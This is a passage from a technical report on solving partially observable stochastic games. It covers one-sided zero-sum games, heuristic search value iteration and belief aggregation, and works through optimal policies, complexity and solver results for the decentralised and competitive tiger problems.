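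$$b'(s') \propto \sum_{s}\sum_{a^2} b(s)\,\delta^2(a^2 \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a^1, a^2)\,O(z^1 \mid a^1, a^2, s').$$

The only change from a lone decision-maker's update is the factor $\delta^2(a^2 \mid s)$.

If player 1 opens with probability 1/3 in the first round, player 2 is indifferent on the treasure, so the revealing rule harms her only in the second round. Player 1 then knows the state and expects $0.9 \times 2/3 = 0.6$ instead of 0.533. If player 2 uses her optimal rule, player 1's expectation for the second round stays at 0.533, because both possible new beliefs lie on the straight, sloping part of the value curve. The two rounds together are worth $0.533(1+\gamma)$, and player 1 can secure this by opening with probability 1/3 both times.

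The pattern holds over more rounds. The informed curve is the largest convex function that never exceeds the uninformed one. It is flat until $p = 1/2$, then rises in a straight line to 2/3 at $p = 1$. By Aumann and Maschler's theorem, adapted to an informed player who minimises, this curve also gives the long-run average value when players who see each other's actions play repeatedly at the same door.

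### A small zero-sum game at every belief

When every player lacks some information, each must reason about the others' beliefs, their beliefs about beliefs, and so on. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, explain why one-sided games avoid this. Player 1 doesn't need to guess what player 2 believes, because player 2 knows the state. Player 2 can work out player 1's belief, because she knows everything player 1 has done and observed. If player 2 saw the state but not player 1's observations, she would have to guess player 1's belief.

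The belief can therefore serve as the state of the game. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study the discounted game with an infinite horizon. Writing $R$ for player 1's expected reward at the current step, the Bellman equation is

$$V(b) = \max_{\delta^1}\min_{\delta^2}\Bigl[R(b,\delta^1,\delta^2) + \gamma\sum_{a^1,\,z^1}\delta^1(a^1)\,\Pr(z^1 \mid b,a^1,\delta^2)\,V(b')\Bigr].$$

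At each belief, the players face a one-step zero-sum game in which player 1 picks a distribution over actions and player 2 picks one for each state. Player 2's rule $\delta^2$ affects both the reward and the new belief $b'$, so the equation accounts for what she loses by revealing the state.

Convexity makes this game solvable. The bracket is linear in $\delta^1$. If $V$ is convex, the bracket is also convex in $\delta^2$, so the minimax theorem applies and the maximum and minimum can be swapped. If $V$ is also the maximum of finitely many linear functions, each stored as a vector $\alpha$ with one number per state, the probability of an observation cancels with the denominator of the belief update, and player 2's problem becomes a linear program. The program has one constraint for each action of player 1, and one for each combination of action, observation and vector.

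Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any first guess converges to the true $V$, because if two guesses differ by at most $\mu$ at every belief, their updates differ by at most $\gamma\mu$.

Player 1 never sees $\delta^2$, so player 1's belief becomes wrong if player 2 departs from her optimal rule. But player 1 can act without knowing the true belief. Each vector gives the value that a specific policy of player 1 guarantees from each state, whatever player 2 does, and the linear program's dual solution gives the policy to continue with after each action and observation. Horák and colleagues' 2020 paper gives an online procedure of this kind and proves that it earns at least the equilibrium value minus a chosen error, a guarantee that some other online methods lack.

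### Heuristic search value iteration

There are infinitely many beliefs, so no algorithm can update them all. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), originally a method for POMDPs, updates only beliefs that matter for the starting point. It keeps two estimates of $V$:

- The lower bound is a maximum of vectors. It starts with the guarantee of a player 1 who acts uniformly at random.
- The upper bound is the lower edge of the convex hull of a set of points. It starts with the values player 1 would have if player 1 saw the state too.

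In the zero-sum door game at $p = 0.9$, the initial lower bound is 0.35, which tossing a coin guarantees, and the initial upper bound is 0.6, the value of seeing the state. Solving the one-step game at that belief moves both bounds to 0.533. The new vector and point also tighten the bounds at other beliefs. At $p = 1/2$, the lower bound reaches the exact value, 0, but the upper bound is still 0.296, and only an update nearer to that belief will close the gap.

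With many steps, the algorithm has to choose the beliefs at which to update its bounds. Starting from $b_0$, it solves the one-step game with the lower bound in place of $V$ and takes player 2's rule from the solution. This rule is optimistic for her, because the lower bound makes her future look better than it is. Each action and observation of player 1 then leads to a new belief. HSVI moves to the one that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, measured by its excess gap weighted by the probability of the observation and the probability, computed from the upper bound, that player 1 takes the action. It stops when no successor has a positive excess gap, then updates both bounds at the visited beliefs in reverse order.

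The excess gap at step $t$ is the distance between the bounds minus a tolerance

$$\rho(t) = \varepsilon\gamma^{-t} - \sum_{i=1}^{t} 2D(U-L)\gamma^{-i},$$

where $U$ and $L$ are the largest and smallest possible returns and $D$ is a small distance between beliefs. The first term grows because an error at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^t$ at the start. A POMDP needs nothing more. In a game, player 2 can adjust her rule to reach a belief arbitrarily close to one that the algorithm has already dealt with, and could do so forever. The second term makes the algorithm work a little harder at each belief, so that everything within distance $D$ is settled too. Only finitely many beliefs can be at least $D$ apart, so the search ends.

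The proof needs a limit on how steep $V$ can be, and Horák and colleagues use $U - L$ times the Euclidean distance between beliefs. This bound is too small when there are more than four states. Take a game whose state never changes, with a return of $U$ in three states and $L$ in three others. Moving the belief from an even spread over the first three states to an even spread over the other three changes the value by $U - L$, but the bound allows a change of only about $0.82(U - L)$. The bound can be repaired with a constant that grows with the number of states, or replaced by half of $U - L$ times the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

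The search may have to go deeper when the discount factor $\gamma$ is closer to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bounds can never be more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ apart, and the search may have to continue until the tolerance grows to that size. If we leave out the second term, a tolerance that starts at 1 takes 59 steps to get there with $\gamma = 0.95$ and 459 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* (Tomášek, Horák and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a test on a pursuit-evasion game on a graph, the original HSVI was not workable with very large discount factors, which one might otherwise use to approximate an undiscounted game.

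### Pursuit, patrols and intruders

In a pursuit-evasion game, a pursuer tries to catch an evader whose position is unknown. *Dynamic Programming for One-sided Partially Observable Pursuit-evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2017) treats the case where the evader sees everything. The value then depends only on the pursuer's position and belief about the evader. HSVI for general one-sided games extends this work to richer observations, whereas in the pursuit games the pursuer learns nothing directly about the evader's position until the capture.

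Few real evaders see everything, but a defender rarely knows what an intruder has found out. Assuming an all-seeing intruder is a precaution, because a policy guarantees at least as much against any other intruder as it does against that one. The precaution can also lower the value a player secures. In the door game at $p = 0.9$, player 1 secures 0.533 by preparing for an informed opponent, but could have secured 0.615 if the opponent was certain to be uninformed.

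Horák and colleagues tested HSVI on pursuit-evasion, patrolling (with and without alarms) and search games, and closely approximated solutions of games with more than 4,000 states. With an improved implementation, the 2020 paper reached 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. Because policies depend on beliefs and vectors rather than complete histories, planning could extend 100 or more turns ahead.

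### Grouping beliefs

Hammar and Alpcan (2026), in *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation*, replace the search with a grid of finitely many representative beliefs and map each new belief to the nearest one. They solve the resulting finite-state game by Shapley's method of repeated updates, with one linear program per representative belief in each round. They then assign every other belief the value of its representative.

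The guarantee concerns how much the true $V$ varies among beliefs that share a representative. If it varies by at most $\varepsilon$ in every group, then the error is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

at every belief. The division by $1-\gamma$ appears because the method may round the belief again at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of at most 10 requires groups in which $V$ varies by no more than 0.1. The error goes to zero as the grid becomes finer, and in a test with two states it was well below the bound on coarse grids.

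A fine grid is only possible with few states. If all probabilities are multiples of 1/10, there are 11 beliefs over two states but 352,716 over twelve.

Hammar and Alpcan compared the method with HSVI on three games, each in four sizes, with $\gamma = 0.99$. In the stopping game, a network operator decides when to reset a system whose components an attacker may have compromised. In the pursuit game, the pursuer searches one cell of a grid per step and catches an evader there with probability 0.5. In the patrolling game, an attacker has to remain undetected at a target for three steps. The times to get within 10 of the true value, in seconds, were:

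| Game | Aggregation | HSVI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 6.85 | 10.55 |
| Pursuit-evasion | 35.28 | 153.93 |
| Patrolling | 55.75 | 321.85 |
| Average | 32.62 | 162.11 |

Hammar and Alpcan's method reduced the average time by 79%, with reductions of 83% in the patrolling game and 35% in the stopping game. They describe it as up to 79% faster, although the reduction in the patrolling game was larger.

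These games are small. The pursuit grids have 3 to 12 cells, and the state is just the evader's cell. Allowing an error of 10 is also lenient on these grids, because a pursuer who catches the evader at most half of the time can never earn more than 50 in total. Given enough time, HSVI ended with slightly smaller errors, although it also supplied the "true" values for the comparison. Hammar and Alpcan describe HSVI as restricted to small games, which is hard to reconcile with the 4,500 states above. The discount factor of 0.99 may be part of the explanation, because it makes HSVI run long searches.

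Aggregation has a clearer advantage when the user knows which beliefs matter. In a stopping game with 500 components and 10,000 possible observations, HSVI was infeasible. Hammar and Alpcan used 100 representative beliefs that assign all probability to zero or one compromised component, because most of the operator's uncertainty concerns those cases. The resulting policies reached low exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play, a reinforcement learning method without guarantees. The measurement relied on approximate best responses, so the true exploitability could be higher.

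### An informed teammate

When the players share the same payoff, player 2 wants to reveal what she knows. Suppose they face the door twice, with $p = 1/2$, and player 1 sees what player 2 did in the first round. Listening and opening are both worth 1 to the team in a single round. But if player 1 opens, player 2 opens if there is treasure and listens if there is a tiger, so player 1 learns which it is. This raises the value of the second round from 1 to 1.5 without lowering the payoff in the first.

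A planner can treat such a team as a single decision-maker who has player 1's belief and chooses, at each step, an action for player 1 and a rule that tells player 2 what to do in each state. Since the planner selects the rule, it can update the belief without having to guess how player 2 acts. The Bellman equation has a maximum where the zero-sum game had a max-min, and methods for POMDPs apply. The difficulty is the number of choices at each step, which is 8 in the door game but about 67 million in a game with twelve states and four actions per player.

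Cunha and colleagues trace the one-sided Dec-POMDP to 2020 work by Xie and colleagues on two-agent teams with one-sided information sharing. As Cunha and colleagues describe the sharing model, player 2 sees all of player 1's actions and observations without penalty, but need not see the state. Her private occupancy state is then a belief over hidden states, which reduces to the state itself only if she also sees the state. Player 1 learns about player 2's actions only through player 1's own observations.

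### A leader who sees the follower's actions

*The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by Zheng, Jung and Lin, drops the assumption that player 2's actions are private. A defender leads, and an attacker who sees the state follows. The players see each other's actions only at the end of each stage, and both then receive the same observation of the new state.

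Each of the attacker's actions is now a clue to the state. Zheng, Jung and Lin address this by letting her deviate slightly and secretly from her best response, losing at most $\varepsilon/(h+1)$ per stage when the horizon is $h$. They then assume that the defender updates the belief from the public observations and the known transitions, but infers nothing from the attacker's choice of action. This assumption is strong because, if $\varepsilon$ is small, she must still play nearly as before, and a defender who knows the game could infer a good deal from her actions.

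Under this assumption, the leader's value over several stages is piecewise linear in the belief but can jump. One of the paper's one-stage games shows why. It has two states, and the defender's best policy changes abruptly when the probability of state 1 passes 1/2. The defender's expected loss then drops from 5.33 to 3.43 in state 1 and rises from 4.67 to 6.57 in state 2. At even odds these changes cancel, and the average loss is 5 under either policy. But if this game follows an earlier stage, the attacker's action in that stage depends on the state. The true odds after that action then differ from the ones the defender is using, so the changes do not cancel.

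A defender who committed to a complete policy for all stages would not have this problem, because the attacker would respond separately from each starting state, and a maximum of linear functions cannot jump inside the range of beliefs. The jumps therefore come from how the defender updates the belief, not from one-sided information or visible actions as such. They also make computation harder, because the number of belief regions the algorithm has to track can grow doubly exponentially with the horizon.

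## The decentralised tiger problem: optimal joint policies

Two agents stand in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. At every step, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door, and both receive the same reward. Unlike the door game, this game lasts several steps, so the agents can listen before opening a door. But each hears its own noisy signal and cannot share it with the other.

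*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) credits the game to Ranjit Nair and colleagues, who introduced it in 2003 as a variation on a tiger problem for a single agent. It has been a standard test for Dec-POMDP algorithms ever since. The rewards are:

| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
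| Both open left | −50 | 20 |
| Both open right | 20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other right | −100 | −100 |
| One opens left, the other listens | −101 | 9 |
| One opens right, the other listens | 9 | −101 |

If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent hears it behind the correct door with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the tiger ends up behind a random door and each agent hears "left" or "right" at random. The agents do not observe their rewards. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) points out that an agent who listens while the other opens a door therefore cannot tell that the problem has been reset.

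### Optimal policies for short horizons

With two steps, the optimal joint policy is to listen twice, for a total reward of −4. If the agents instead listened once and then each opened the door opposite the sound, they would hear the tiger behind different doors with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255 and so open different doors, for a reward of −100. The expected reward of the second step would be −12.2, compared with −2 for listening again.

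The agents cannot compare what they heard. If they could, they would open a door only when they had heard the same thing, and the total value over the two steps would be 10.8.

With three steps, the agents listen twice. An agent who has heard the tiger on the same side both times then opens the other door, and an agent who has heard it once on each side listens again. The possible results of the third step are:

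| Third step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.5220 | 20 | 10.440 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 0.3685 | 9 | 3.316 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.130 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.251 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.159 |
| Both open the tiger door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.025 |

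The contributions add up to 9.19. Subtracting 4 for the first two steps gives an optimal value of 5.19.

The same calculation gives the values for longer horizons:

| Horizon | Policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Listen twice | −4.00 |
| 3 | Listen twice, open if both sounds agree | 5.19 |
| 4 | Listen three times, open if all three agree | 4.80 |
| 5 | Listen four times, open if at least three agree | 7.03 |
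| 6 | Play the three-step policy twice | 10.38 |

Exact solvers have found nothing better at any of these horizons. The value falls from horizon 3 to horizon 4 because the agents must act at every step, and an extra round of listening reduces the value by 2. Three sounds always give a majority, but opening a door based on the majority would be worth only 0.05 over the four steps, because the agents would open different doors 11% of the time. An agent who requires all three sounds to agree often listens while its partner opens, which loses much less reward than opening different doors.

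The policies in the table treat the two doors alike, so the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door when a policy ends. Agents who then ignore everything they have heard face the original problem again, which is why the six-step policy works. The value for $m + n$ steps is therefore at least the sum of the values for $m$ and $n$ steps. This bound will be useful for checking solver results at long horizons.

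### How many joint policies there are

As explained earlier, a team loses nothing by restricting itself to deterministic policies. An agent with a deterministic policy can reconstruct its own past actions from its observations, so its policy only needs one action for each sequence of observations. With two possible observations, a policy for horizon $\ell$ specifies $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{\ell-1} = 2^\ell - 1$ actions. There are three choices for each, and two agents:

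| Horizon | Actions to specify per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would need about two and a half days for horizon 4 and 12 trillion years for horizon 5.

Shared randomness would not help the agents either. If they chose their policies using the same coin toss before play, their expected return would be the average of the returns of two joint policies, and the better of these does at least as well on its own. The same is true of signals that arrive during play, provided they carry no information about the tiger, because one can draw all of them in advance.

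It requires that each agent can remember its whole history. In *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012), each agent has only a few memory states, and a shared random signal greatly increased the value the optimiser reached in the tiger problem. Agents with so little memory cannot store a long plan drawn in advance, so a signal that arrives at every step can coordinate them in ways they could not manage alone.

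### Why the problem is NEXP-complete

Bernstein and colleagues showed that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with value at least $K$ is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, or NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. Here the proof is the joint policy, which is exponentially long in the horizon when written as a table and takes exponential time to evaluate.

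Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem is as hard as any in the class by encoding a tiling puzzle as a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a huge square grid can be filled with tiles of a few types while obeying rules about which types may be neighbours. In the game, each player receives the coordinates of one cell and answers with a tile type. The team loses if the players name different types for the same cell, or types for neighbouring cells that break the rules. Neither player knows which cell the other received, so they can be certain of winning only if both answer from the same valid tiling. Coordinates take few bits, so a short game can encode an exponentially large grid.

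Planning for a single agent with a hidden state and a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. Complexity theorists believe that this problem is easier than the decentralised one, but they have not proved it.

Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues cite a 2003 proof that finding a joint policy within a fixed absolute error of the optimum is also NEXP-complete. Unless NEXP equals the class of problems solvable in exponential time, no exponential-time method can guarantee that accuracy on every problem. But these are worst-case results, and Oliehoek and colleagues solved many test problems at much longer horizons than the number of policies would suggest.

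The sequence form, familiar from Kuhn poker, is one way to avoid listing policies. It leads to a linear program in a zero-sum game, but in a team both players maximise a return that contains products of their sequence weights. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, reformulated the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method solved the tiger problem at horizon 4 in 72 seconds, while earlier algorithms took several hours.

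Another approach builds the joint policy forward from the first step and discards a partial policy once an optimistic estimate of its final value falls below the value of a complete policy already found. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, compare three such estimates, each of which gives the agents information they do not have. At horizon 2 of the tiger problem, the estimates are:

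- 18 if the agents see the state after their first action;
- 10.8 if they share what they hear immediately;
- −4 if they share it one step late, which is the true value here because the game ends before the news arrives.

A tighter estimate lets the search discard more policies but takes longer to compute.

### Where alternating best responses stop

A method that takes less computation fixes one agent's policy, computes the other's best response, and then switches roles until neither agent can improve. Each round solves a single-agent problem and never lowers the return. The method stops at a Nash equilibrium, which in a team may be far from optimal.

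The tiger problem has a very poor equilibrium of this kind. If one agent opens the left door at every step, the other learns nothing by listening, because listening is informative only when both agents do it. The other agent's expected reward per step is −15 for opening the left door too, −46 for listening and −100 for opening the right door, so its best response is to open the left door every time. The same is true for its partner. Over three steps this equilibrium has a value of −45, while the optimal value is 5.19.

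The starting point decides where the method ends up. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, use a one-step team game to show this:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 2 | −10 |
| **Second action** | −10 | 6 |

Alternating best responses lead to a return of 2 if both agents start by choosing their first action with probability 0.9, but 6 if they start at 0.1. The agent who updates first chooses its first action whenever its partner does so with probability above 4/7. If the partner's starting probability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the method ends at the poorer equilibrium 43% of the time.

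The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is to make the agents risk-seeking at first. An agent then maximises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda X}\bigr]$$

instead of its expected return $\mathbb{E}[X]$, where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to high returns. In the example, with a partner who chooses the first action with probability 0.9, the agent switches to its second action once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.55. The partner follows, and both get 6. The algorithm gradually reduces $\lambda$ to return to the original objective.

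The method also changes policies only a little at a time. With full best responses, the policies would become deterministic after the first round, so some situations would never arise and the agents would have no reason to improve their behaviour there. For agents with a fixed number of memory states, the method runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. Sinha and colleagues report near-optimal returns on several standard problems, but the method is only guaranteed to converge to a local optimum.

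### The occupancy state after one round of listening

Planning step by step requires a description of the situation the agents have reached. The probability of the tiger's position is not enough, because it is 1/2 on each side both at the start and after both agents listen, although each agent knows more after listening.

The occupancy state also includes the private histories. After both agents have listened once, it consists of eight probabilities:

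| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2 heard | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.36125 | 0.01125 |
| Left | Right | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Right | Left | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Right | Right | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85.

If agent 1 heard the tiger on the left, the first two rows apply, and dividing them by their sum, 0.5, gives agent 1's private occupancy state. In this state, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and agent 2 also heard it on the left with probability (0.36125 + 0.01125) / 0.5 = 0.745. Agent 1 is therefore more certain of the tiger's position than of what its partner believes, which is why opening at the second step is such a bad idea.

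A player needs only its private occupancy state to compute a best response when the other players' policies are fixed. Cunha and colleagues prove this by showing that this state determines the player's expected reward for each action, the probabilities of its next observation, and its next private occupancy state. They also show that the full occupancy state is an average of one player's private occupancy states, weighted by the probabilities of that player's histories. Here the weights are 1/2 for having heard left and 1/2 for having heard right.

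Different histories can lead to the same private occupancy state. An agent who heard left and then right has the same information about the tiger and the other agent as one who heard right and then left, so the team loses nothing if the agent acts the same way in both cases. After ten rounds of joint listening, an agent has 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible counts of how often it heard left. Oliehoek and colleagues' solver merges equivalent histories as it searches, which can make it exponentially faster.

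### A planner who sees no histories

A hypothetical planner chooses both agents' policies before play. For each step, the planner picks a joint decision rule, such as "open the right door if you heard left twice, open the left door if you heard right twice, and otherwise listen". The planner never learns what the agents hear, but each agent can apply its own part of the rule to its own history.

Let $\omega_t(s, h)$ be the probability of state $s$ and joint history $h = (h^1, \dots, h^n)$ at step $t$, and let $\delta_t(h)$ be the joint action that a deterministic rule prescribes. The expected reward at this step is

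$$R(\omega_t, \delta_t) = \sum_{s,h} \omega_t(s,h)\, r(s, \delta_t(h)),$$

and the next occupancy state is

$$\omega_{t+1}\bigl(s', (h, a, z)\bigr) = \sum_s \omega_t(s,h)\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, O(z \mid a, s'), \qquad a = \delta_t(h).$$

Histories in which the agents take an action other than $\delta_t(h)$ have probability zero.

Both formulas depend on earlier decisions only through $\omega_t$. If two different sequences of past rules lead to the same occupancy state, any continuation therefore has the same expected return after either of them, and the planner can forget how the agents got there. The optimal values satisfy

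$$V_t(\omega_t) = \max_{\delta_t} \bigl[R(\omega_t, \delta_t) + \gamma V_{t+1}(\omega_{t+1})\bigr],$$

with $V_\ell = 0$ after the last step.

The planner's problem has a single decision-maker, and it has no randomness because the current occupancy state and the chosen rule determine the next occupancy state. Single-agent methods therefore apply, but the problem is much larger than the original game. The tiger problem has two hidden states, whereas the occupancy state after three rounds of joint listening has 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 entries. Cunha and colleagues also let the planner see any public observations. The next occupancy state then depends on these observations too, so the equation averages over them.

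### Why the value function is piecewise linear and convex

Jilles Dibangoye, Christopher Amato, Olivier Buffet and François Charpillet proved in 2016 that the optimal value function of a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is piecewise linear and convex in the occupancy state. The proof below is a simpler one from Cunha and colleagues.

First fix a joint policy $\pi$ for the remaining steps. Let $v^\pi_t(s,h)$ be the expected return from step $t$ onwards if the state is $s$ and the joint history is $h$. These two determine the probabilities of all later actions, states and observations, so $v^\pi_t(s,h)$ does not depend on the occupancy state. The planner's expected return is the average

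$$V^\pi_t(\omega) = \sum_{s,h} \omega(s,h)\, v^\pi_t(s,h),$$

which is linear in $\omega$.

The planner wants the highest of these returns. In a team game, the planner only needs to consider deterministic policies, and there are finitely many of them for a finite horizon. Therefore

$$V_t(\omega) = \max_{\pi \text{ deterministic}} \; \sum_{s,h} \omega(s,h)\, v^\pi_t(s,h)$$

is a maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex.

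To see the shape on a graph, suppose that the tiger starts on the left with probability $b$. The agents listen once and have one step left. There are 81 joint decision rules for this last step, and each gives a straight line in $b$. For $b$ of at least 1/2, only three of them matter:

$$V_1(b) = \max\bigl(-2,\; 45.025\,b - 28.325,\; 70\,b - 50\bigr).$$

The first line is for both agents listening. The second is for each agent opening the right door if it heard left and listening if it heard right. The third is for both opening the right door regardless of what they heard. The best rule changes at $b \approx 0.585$ and again at $b \approx 0.868$. For $b$ below 1/2, the graph is the mirror image.

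Because the agents share a common reward, the proof can restrict attention to deterministic policies and treat every choice as a maximisation. With an opponent, as in the zero-sum door game, there would be a minimum inside the maximum.

### Point-based methods

A point-based method computes the value function at selected occupancy states and uses the results everywhere else. It stores one linear function, or vector, for each joint policy it has found. Each vector gives the true return of its policy at any occupancy state, so the highest value among the vectors is a lower bound on the optimal value there.

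Suppose the method has solved the last step of the tiger problem at $b = 0.5$, where the agents listen, and at $b = 1$, where they open the right door. At $b = 0.75$, the two stored vectors give −2 and 2.5, so the value is at least 2.5. By convexity, it is at most 9, halfway between the known values −2 and 20. An update at $b = 0.75$ finds the rule that depends on what the agents heard, which has a value of 5.44 there. The new vector improves the lower bound at all beliefs from 0.585 to 0.868.

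The update is the expensive part. Take a vector $\alpha$ stored for the next step and define

$$\beta(s,h,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',z} P(s' \mid s,a)\, O(z \mid a,s')\, \alpha\bigl(s',(h,a,z)\bigr).$$

The method then looks for the joint decision rule that maximises

$$\sum_{s,h} \omega(s,h)\, \beta\bigl(s,h,\delta(h)\bigr).$$

A planner cannot choose the best action for each joint history separately, because each agent knows only its own part of the history and must act the same way whatever the other part is. After three rounds of joint listening in the tiger problem, each agent has eight possible histories and $3^8 = 6{,}561$ decision rules, which gives about 43 million joint rules. Mixed-integer programs can avoid listing all of them, but in the worst case the computation still grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps.

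### Choosing for one agent at a time

In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) split each of the planner's decisions into one decision per agent. The planner first picks a decision rule for agent 1 and then, knowing that rule, picks one for agent 2. The optimal value stays the same, because maximising over pairs of rules is equivalent to finding the best rule for agent 2 given each possible rule for agent 1, then choosing the best of those pairs. The agents still act at the same time, and agent 2 does not see agent 1's action.

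Between the two decisions, the occupancy state also records what agent 1 will do after each of its histories. Peralez and colleagues prove that the value function remains piecewise linear and convex at these intermediate points, by the same argument as before. The planner now makes $n\ell$ decisions instead of $\ell$, but each one is much easier. For a stored vector, the best action for an agent with private history $h^i$ is the one that maximises

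$$\sum_{s,\,h^{-i}} \omega(s,h)\, \beta(s,h,a^i),$$

where $h^{-i}$ stands for the histories of the other agents. The planner can solve this separately for each $h^i$. With eight histories and three actions, it compares 24 sums per agent for each stored vector, whereas the joint decision had 43 million candidates.

Peralez and colleagues describe this as a drop from doubly exponential to polynomial complexity. But the update is polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, which itself grows exponentially with the number of steps. The NEXP-completeness result still applies, so the difficulty must lie elsewhere. The stored vector already fixes a rule for agent 2, and the planner chooses agent 1's rule as a best response to it. A planner with too few vectors can therefore get stuck, just as alternating best responses do.

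Their algorithm, a version of the reinforcement learning method SARSA, keeps only one vector per decision and has to explore in other ways. It sometimes follows simple heuristic policies, and it accepts changes that lower the return, with a probability that decreases over time. It finds a policy within any chosen error of the optimum if it runs long enough, but the proof gives no useful limit on how long that takes.

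### What current solvers achieve

Peralez and colleagues compared the sequential method with the same algorithm choosing joint rules, and with two learning methods, A2C and independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns by itself. Each run had one processor core and one hour, and they report the best of three runs. They also list earlier results of FB-HSVI, a heuristic search over occupancy states for two agents. The table compares these results for the tiger problem with the values from repeating the short policies above:

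| Method | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 15.18 | 30.37 | 67.09 | 170.91 |
| Joint | 15.18 | 30.37 | 67.09 | 169.30 |
| FB-HSVI | 15.18 | 28.75 | 67.09 | 170.90 |
| A2C | −0.78 | −25.08 | −62.23 | −184.71 |
| Q-learning | −1.30 | −14.61 | −50.72 | −165.42 |
| Short policies repeated | 15.18 | 32.98 | 67.09 | 170.91 |

For horizons 10, 40 and 100, the last row repeats the three-step policy as often as possible and finishes with the four-step policy. The best solver results match its value to two decimals. At horizon 20, no solver found the optimum, because playing the three-step policy five times and then the five-step policy is worth 5 × 5.191 + 7.026 = 32.98, 2.61 more than the best result in the comparison. The solver values at long horizons are therefore best read as lower bounds.

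The two learning methods do badly. Agents who listened at all 100 steps would get −200, and independent learning improved on that by less than 35. Training each agent separately makes it hard to find a policy that works only if both agents wait for enough evidence.

The sequential method has a clearer advantage on larger problems. In a box-pushing task over 100 steps, it reached a value of 2,366, compared with 1,895 for the joint version. Over 40 steps, it reached 941, compared with 636 for FB-HSVI. In a Mars rover task over 100 steps, it reached 255, while the joint version ran out of time. Peralez and colleagues say that the sequential version outperforms the joint one on all the two-agent problems, but the two tie in about half of the tests, mostly on the easier problems.

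The experiments also included versions of the tiger problem with three to five agents, using a reward adapted to larger teams. With three agents and ten steps, the sequential method reached 11.29 and the joint version did not finish. With five agents, the joint version finished only at horizon 2. The sequential method finished at every horizon up to 10, but its results are not all close to optimal. It reached 3.84 over four steps, and playing that policy twice would earn at least 7.68 over eight steps, but the method reached only −5.43.

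## The competitive tiger problem: value when both sides have private information

The agents in the decentralised tiger problem would have gained by sharing what they heard, whereas rivals would rather keep it secret. In 2015, Auke Wiggers turned the tiger problem into two zero-sum games, both now standard tests for solvers. According to Delage and colleagues, each player in Competitive Tiger has four actions and three possible observations, while in Adversarial Tiger player 1 has three actions, player 2 has two, and each has two possible observations. Both games have only two hidden states, but in Competitive Tiger the number of possible private histories for each player grows twelvefold with every step, reaching 1,885 over four steps and 22,621 over five.

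That is too many to work through by hand, so the calculations below use a related game constructed for this report. A treasure is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and a tiger is behind the other. Player 1 is a hunter and player 2 is a guard. Each hears the tiger once, on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. A "left" signal means that the player heard the tiger on the right, which suggests the treasure is on the left. The hunter then opens one door while the guard locks one. If the hunter opens the treasure door and the guard has locked the other door, the guard pays the hunter 1. Otherwise nobody pays.

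In equilibrium, both players follow their signals. If the guard does this, the treasure door is unlocked with probability 0.15 wherever the treasure is, so the hunter should pick the door more likely to hide the treasure. If the hunter does this, the hunter picks the treasure door with probability 0.85 wherever the treasure is, so the guard should lock the door more likely to hide it. The hunter wins when the hunter's signal is right and the guard's is wrong, so the value is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275.

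### Concave in one player's histories, convex in the other's

As in the team game, an occupancy state describes the situation after the players have listened. Wiggers and colleagues split an occupancy state $\omega$ into two factors:

$$\omega(s, h^1, h^2) = \mu^1(h^1)\; c^1(s, h^2 \mid h^1).$$

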